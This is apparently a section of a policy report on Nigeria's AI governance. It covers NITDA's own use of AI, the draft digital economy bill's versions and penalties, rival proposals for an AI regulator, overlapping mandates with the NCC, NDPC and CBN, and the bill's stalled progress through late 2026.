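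### AI inside NITDA

According to NCAIR's compilation, NITDA's AI Transformation Roadmap, the agency's plan for using AI in its own offices, has four parts: processing documents, managing work and deadlines, helping to write regulation, and preserving what staff know. Generative AI would produce first drafts of rules. "Agentic" AI, which can carry out a series of steps by itself, would coordinate work between departments, according to Madueke's analysis in allAfrica.

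NITDA says some of this is already in use. IT Pulse reported that staff scan official letters at the agency's gates, and an AI system sends each one to the right officer based on its keywords and subject. The system then tracks whether the officer deals with the letter in time. Abdullahi says that employees who used to handle paper files have become "AI assistants" and "AI administrators", according to ITEdgeNews' *NITDA DG urges responsible AI adoption, human accountability*. He also insists that a person must remain responsible for what the systems do. This matters most in drafting rules, because companies can face penalties under them.

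Tech Digest reported that NITDA treats itself as a "sandbox", or testing ground, before wider use in government. Accurate results therefore matter beyond the agency. The roadmap's 18 months ended in September 2026, although IT Pulse quoted a NITDA description of a three-year plan, which may be a longer version of the same one. Scanners at the gate and new job titles show that NITDA has been active, but only before-and-after processing times and a count of users would show whether it met the roadmap's targets for speed and staff use.

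### The four answers for each programme

| Programme | Announced by | Paid for by | Run by | Results, and who reports them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3MTT | Ministry | Airtel, the EU, UNDP and Denmark, among others | Minister's office with NITDA; outside trainers | 135,000 trained out of a target of 3 million (ministry) |
| Google.org grant | Ministry | Google.org, ₦2.8 billion | Data Science Nigeria | 16,500 or 20,000 trained, probably with this grant (NCAIR) |
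| Digital Literacy for All | NITDA | No funder named | NITDA | Target only: 95% by 2030 (NITDA) |
| N-ATLAS | Ministry | No funder named | Awarri, with NITDA and NCAIR | Models released, with human ratings (Awarri) |
| GovGuide Nigeria | Ministry and Meta | No funder named | Publica AI, with NCAIR | Launched, without usage figures (ministry) |
| AI Scaling Hub | Ministry and Gates Foundation | Gates Foundation, up to $7.5 million | Lagos Business School; Galaxy Backbone for computing | Launched, with no results at that point (ministry) |
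| AI Transformation Roadmap | NITDA | Presumably NITDA | NITDA | Document routing and deadline tracking in use (NITDA) |

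## Who should regulate AI: NITDA, the sector regulators or a new body

Nigeria has no AI regulator. The digital economy bill would make NITDA the regulator, although it also promotes AI and uses it in its own offices. Telecoms operators want each sector's existing regulator to keep the technical work, while other proposals would create a new body.

### The versions of the bill

The ministry proposed the bill in 2024, and its text has changed so much since then that people discussing it may be referring to different versions.

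The earliest version of the bill is the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's July 2024 draft, *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2024* (2024). The next is the National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill 2025* (2025). THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) reports that Shuaib Salisu, the bill's Senate sponsor, said in July 2026 that he had amended it again that year to match the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The latest version may be quite different, since he described a 78-page document and the 2025 text has 58 numbered pages.

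| | July 2024 draft | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| AI rules | One line on regulating emerging technologies (s. 63) | Seven sections (ss. 63–69), plus supervised test schemes |
| Penalties | For companies, at least ₦10 million for a first offence and ₦30 million for later ones, unless another penalty applies | For breaches by AI providers and users, up to ₦10 million or 2% of Nigerian revenue, whichever is higher |
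| Risk classes | None | NITDA may create them with the minister's approval (s. 65) |
| Conflict with other laws | The bill prevails on digital economy matters (s. 62) | No general rule |
| Disputes between agencies | Negotiation, then the Attorney General (s. 62) | No general procedure |

TechCabal's account of the November 2025 public hearing matches the 2024 draft on the prevailing clause and the Attorney General. But it reports fines of "up to" ₦30 million for companies, while the draft sets that figure as a minimum. BusinessDay (2025) quoted a narrower clause, under which the bill would prevail only on digital and electronic records. The 2025 text doesn't contain that clause, so more than two versions probably circulated.

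### What NITDA could do under the 2025 text

In the 2025 text, "artificial intelligence agents" are the people and organisations (not software) that develop, deploy, sell or operate AI systems for use in Nigeria, including foreign companies and public bodies. Their systems would have to be fair, explainable, safe and open to human oversight, and people would have to be able to contest decisions. NITDA could change these principles by regulation.

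Its enforcement powers would be broad:

- **Audits:** NITDA could demand documents, carry out inspections, accredit independent auditors and require audits or impact assessments.
- **Suspension:** it could halt activities involving AI systems that pose "imminent or serious risks".
- **Orders:** it could make an organisation fix a violation, compensate the people it harmed or account for the profits.
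- **Penalties:** it could impose a penalty of up to ₦10 million or 2% of the previous year's Nigerian revenue, whichever is higher.

Press reports often leave out "whichever is higher", which makes the penalty look smaller than it is. The 2% limit exceeds ₦10 million once revenue passes ₦500 million, so a bank with ₦100 billion in revenue could owe ₦2 billion.

Accounts of the risk classes differ too. Salisu told the July 2026 summit that the bill sorts AI systems into "about four or five" categories, but the 2025 text has none. Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* correctly reports that under that text NITDA would set the classes later, after weighing factors such as how severe the possible harm is and whether it can be reversed. Salisu may have been describing the 2026 amendments.

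Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria to pass AI law* reported that developers would have to provide annual impact assessments. The 2025 text makes the minister responsible for the annual report, although NITDA could require assessments from developers.

The protections against misuse of these powers are weak. NITDA "may" publish draft rules for comment but doesn't have to. It must investigate before it penalises anyone, but the AI sections include no right to a hearing and no appeal procedure. A company that NITDA removes from a test scheme would at least get written reasons and a chance to respond. Companies could presumably challenge a penalty in court.

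### The case for NITDA

Supporters of the bill argue that overlapping mandates and inconsistent enforcement have slowed Nigeria's digital progress. TechCabal counts roughly nine relevant regulators, including the consumer protection and broadcasting commissions. If a hospital, a bank and a phone company bought the same AI model, their regulators could each set a different rule for explaining the model's decisions. A single agency could write one rule for all of them and also cover employers and schools that no technology regulator supervises closely.

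NITDA already has an AI centre and a legal mandate over information technology, so the government wouldn't have to build an agency from nothing. Abdullahi also argues for acting early. He accepts that regulators cannot get ahead of innovation, but iAfrica quotes him as saying that regulation is about "influencing market, economic and societal behaviour". Companies would find it easier to add record-keeping and human review while still designing their systems.

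Tijani's main argument at the hearing was economic growth. He said the AI framework would help Nigeria "leapfrog in competitiveness and productivity", according to allAfrica, and PRNigeria (2025) reported that he assured stakeholders their concerns would be considered. Growth may be a good reason to want clear rules, but it gives little reason for NITDA in particular to write them.

### The telecoms operators' alternative

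The Association of Licensed Telecommunications Operators of Nigeria (ALTON) supported the bill's aims at the hearing but objected to the breadth of NITDA's powers. Its chairman, Gbenga Adebayo, proposed that NITDA lead on digital policy, electronic government and standards, and that the NCC keep networks, infrastructure and digital services. NITDA would oversee AI policy, and sector regulators would handle the technical regulation of AI.

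This plan makes good use of the NCC's knowledge of how phone networks fail and the Central Bank of Nigeria (CBN)'s knowledge of how a bad lending model can damage a bank. ALTON also asked for a formal framework for cooperation among NITDA, the NCC, the NDPC and the National Security Adviser's office.

Adebayo said the UK, India and the EU use this dual structure. The UK is a reasonable example because it relies heavily on existing regulators. The EU is a weaker one because its AI Act is a single law for all sectors, although financial supervisors and other specialist bodies help enforce it.

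ALTON's members have an interest in avoiding a second regulator. Its proposal would also give the NCC "digital services", a phrase broad enough to include internet platforms, which NITDA already regulates through a code of practice. According to allAfrica, the NCC was among the bodies that endorsed the bill at the hearing. This is weak evidence that the NCC has no concerns, because the NCC belongs to the ministry that proposed the bill.

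### A new regulator

The National AI Strategy, which the ministry led, calls for an independent AI governance regulator, but the ministry's bill gives that role to NITDA. The two could be consistent if NITDA were only the interim regulator, but the bill's 2025 text has no provision for transferring NITDA's powers to another body.

The National Artificial Intelligence Commission (Establishment) Bill of 2025 would create a commission to oversee AI development, according to Adaramola. An earlier bill, from 2021, for an AI and robotics agency never passed. In December 2024, lawmakers consolidated the AI bills introduced since 2021 for a second reading.

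A new body would have no AI products of its own to defend, and it could hire specialists, whereas an existing regulator would be adding AI to a long list of duties. But it would also add another agency to a system that many people think has too many, and it could take years to become useful. Even a new body's independence would depend on who appoints its members, who can remove them and where its money comes from.

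### The National AI Trust

The National AI Trust is a separate proposal, and it probably wouldn't regulate AI. ITPulse's *Nigeria launches National Artificial Intelligence Trust* (2025) reported that Tijani announced in February 2025 that the Federal Executive Council had approved the trust. Its planned members are ten AI experts, the communications minister and the minister responsible for science and technology. They would raise money, provide strategic oversight and guide AI development.

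In June 2026 Tijani presented his vision for the Trust at Warwick Business School in London. *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that he described it as the first institution of its kind in the world. According to allAfrica, the Trust would guide the next phase of AI adoption, investment and responsible innovation. This role is somewhat wider than in 2025, when the emphasis was on securing investment. But sixteen months after cabinet approval, Tijani was still presenting a vision rather than the work of a functioning body.

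Neither announcement gave the Trust powers to make binding rules, inspect companies or fine them. "Oversight" more likely means overseeing investments and strategy, because it appears alongside raising money, though it could mean supervising AI generally. The Trust would need legislation to regulate companies, and it would not be independent of the government because two of its members are ministers.

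### Would a prevailing clause end the conflicts?

Section 62 of the 2024 draft has four steps for dealing with overlapping powers:

1. On digital economy and e-government matters, the bill would override every other law except the Constitution.
2. Where another regulator already covers an industry, both would have jurisdiction, but NITDA would take precedence.
3. NITDA would negotiate agreements with other public bodies on sharing the work.
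4. If talks failed, the disagreement would go to the Attorney General "in the case of a large merger, for advice on public interest grounds".

The fourth step would do very little. Read literally, its wording limits referrals to mergers. That makes no sense in a dispute between NITDA and the NCC, and the wording looks like a leftover from competition law. Even without it, the Attorney General would only give advice.

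The clause also doesn't define what counts as a digital economy matter, and the term is missing from the draft's list of definitions. Suppose a phone company uses AI to decide which traffic to slow when its network is busy. NITDA could call this AI regulation and the NCC could call it network management. They would have to agree on which it is before they could use the clause to decide whose rules apply. Lawyers at Olisa Agbakoba Legal warned in October 2024, apparently correctly, that this part of the draft would probably lead to clashes, according to Nairametrics' *Lawyers fault N10 million fine provision in Nigeria's Digital Economy and E-Governance* (2024).

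The 2025 text drops the general override, but the overlap remains. It takes some care over the NDPC's role by requiring AI providers and users to cooperate with the commission and obey the Data Protection Act. But breaking that Act would also break the AI principles, so NITDA and the NDPC could both penalise a company for the same conduct. The main AI sections do not mention the NCC. NITDA would have to work with sector regulators on test schemes, but could audit or suspend a phone company's AI system without consulting the NCC.

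Other legislation could make the overlap worse. *New NIMC law turns identity into critical digital infrastructure* (Eleanya, 2026) reports that a new law has made the National Identity Management Commission responsible for digital public infrastructure and the encryption keys that verify identities online. Section 47 of the 2025 text requires NITDA to regulate both. According to Adaramola, a separate data sovereignty bill would require NITDA to approve every transfer of Nigerian users' data abroad. The Data Protection Act, by contrast, allows many transfers without prior approval.

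ALTON's cooperation framework would help more than a prevailing clause if it set deadlines and named someone to make the final decision. Tijani could settle some disputes between NITDA, the NCC and the NDPC informally because all three are in his portfolio, but the CBN is outside it.

### Independence and the government's own systems

NITDA would regulate a technology it promotes. Its AI centre helped with the N-ATLAS language models, and the agency uses AI to route its letters. Under the 2025 text, the minister, who also promotes AI, could influence the agency by approving the risk classes, issuing general policy directives and publishing the annual report on AI systems.

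Tijani's power to approve the risk classes matters most. His ministry launched GovGuide, the government's chatbot, and he could block a rule that classed such chatbots as high-risk. It isn't clear that his general directives could stop a particular investigation, but his say over the Director-General's removal might.

NITDA's experience with AI could also make it a better regulator, and moving the job to the NCC or the NDPC would keep regulation under the same ministry. NITDA could probably judge a private hospital or lender fairly, because neither the agency nor the minister would usually have a stake in the result. NITDA seems much less likely to suspend N-ATLAS or GovGuide, where there is such a stake.

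The 2025 text covers public bodies, so in theory NITDA would check the ministry's systems as well as its own. Section 47 would also give NITDA's existing clearance of IT projects a firmer legal basis, but NITDA would still run the process.

Fines would have little effect on a ministry. It earns little or no revenue, so the maximum fine would usually be ₦10 million, and the public would pay it. The Olisa Agbakoba lawyers made a similar objection to the fines in the 2024 draft and suggested demoting or dismissing the officials responsible. An order to compensate the people harmed would at least help them directly.

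Madueke argues in allAfrica that an agency using a supplier's model must be able to find out how the model reached a decision and trace the cause of an error. She also asks who oversees public-sector AI. Independent auditors could do some of this oversight, but NITDA would accredit them. The Auditor General would be a better choice for the ministry's and NITDA's systems because the office is outside the ministry. It would need staff who can test AI models.

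### A refused loan

Suppose a lender in Lagos uses an AI tool to score applicants from their phone and payment records. The tool rejects a market trader's application for a ₦300,000 loan, and no one at the company looks at it.

Under present law, she can rely on section 37 of the Data Protection Act, which limits fully automated decisions. Even where an exception applies, she can ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. The NDPC can investigate, and section 48 already allows it to order compensation and impose penalties. The maximum penalty for major data users is similar to the one in the bill.

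These rights haven't solved the problem. In its 2024 annual report, quoted by Madueke, the NDPC called the neglect of human involvement "quite notorious in credit scoring". It also strongly suspects that many people have lost benefits without learning the real reason. In June 2026 the commission was starting work on data protection rules for financial services, according to NALTF's *Senate, NDPC Collaborate to Strengthen Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

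The 2025 text would add several steps:

1. The lender and the company that built the tool would both have duties. They would have to explain its limits, keep records and look for discriminatory results.
2. NITDA could put credit scoring in a risk class, if the minister approved.
3. After a complaint, NITDA could demand the records and order an audit. If it found a serious risk, it could suspend the tool.
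4. If NITDA found a violation, it could order compensation and a penalty. For a lender with ₦5 billion in Nigerian revenue, the limit would be ₦100 million.

The trader would gain most from the audit and from the duties on the tool's builder. An audit could show, for example, that the tool rejects market traders who repay as reliably as salaried workers. Her basic right to challenge the refusal wouldn't change much, because the present system's main weakness is enforcement.

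The lender could face NITDA, the NDPC and the CBN over one refusal. BusinessDay expected the bill to reduce the CBN's influence over financial technology companies, but the effect depends heavily on the version. The 2024 draft would give NITDA precedence, while the 2025 text has no rule on precedence. allAfrica reported that the Senate passed another bill on 10 November 2026 to let the CBN designate large financial technology companies as systemically important and supervise them more closely. That would strengthen the CBN's claim to handle the case if the lender were large enough to be designated.

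### Where the bill stands

The government and the bill's sponsors have repeatedly predicted that it would soon become law:

- **July 2024:** the ministry's draft entered the Senate as SB. 498, according to Igboanugo (2025), in *E-Governance Unlocked*.
- **July 2025:** the Senate gave the 2025 bill its first reading on the 3rd, according to Adesanya, in *Bill on e-Governance, Digital Economy Scales Second Reading at Senate*. The second reading followed on the 8th, as Radio Nigeria Kaduna's *Senate passes 4 bills to second reading, considers NCC budget, other reports* (2025) recorded.
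- **10 November 2025:** at the public hearing, Tijani said he looked forward to the President signing the bill by the end of the week, according to TechCabal. allAfrica reported that he expected it that month.
- **March 2026:** this was the next date by which lawmakers expected to approve the bill, according to iAfrica.
- **June 2026:** Salisu said that the bill was in its third reading and would be ready for assent "in the next few weeks or months", as The Guardian Nigeria's *Senate to pass digital economy bill for e-governance, amend cybercrime act* reported.
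- **July 2026:** THISDAY reported on the 9th that the bill was still in its third reading, with Salisu expecting it to become law within weeks. The Senate then adjourned until September, according to Ogundapo (2026), in *NASS Roundup*.

In May 2026 the National Assembly's official tracker page for the bill, *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025), listed no readings, although the Senate had held at least two.

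As of early December 2026, the bill is most likely still pending. No report of a final vote or the President's signature seems to have appeared since July, and in September Madueke was still treating the choice of regulator as unsettled. Both chambers must agree on a text before the President can sign it. If the bill hasn't passed when the current National Assembly's term ends in June 2027, it would normally have to start again.
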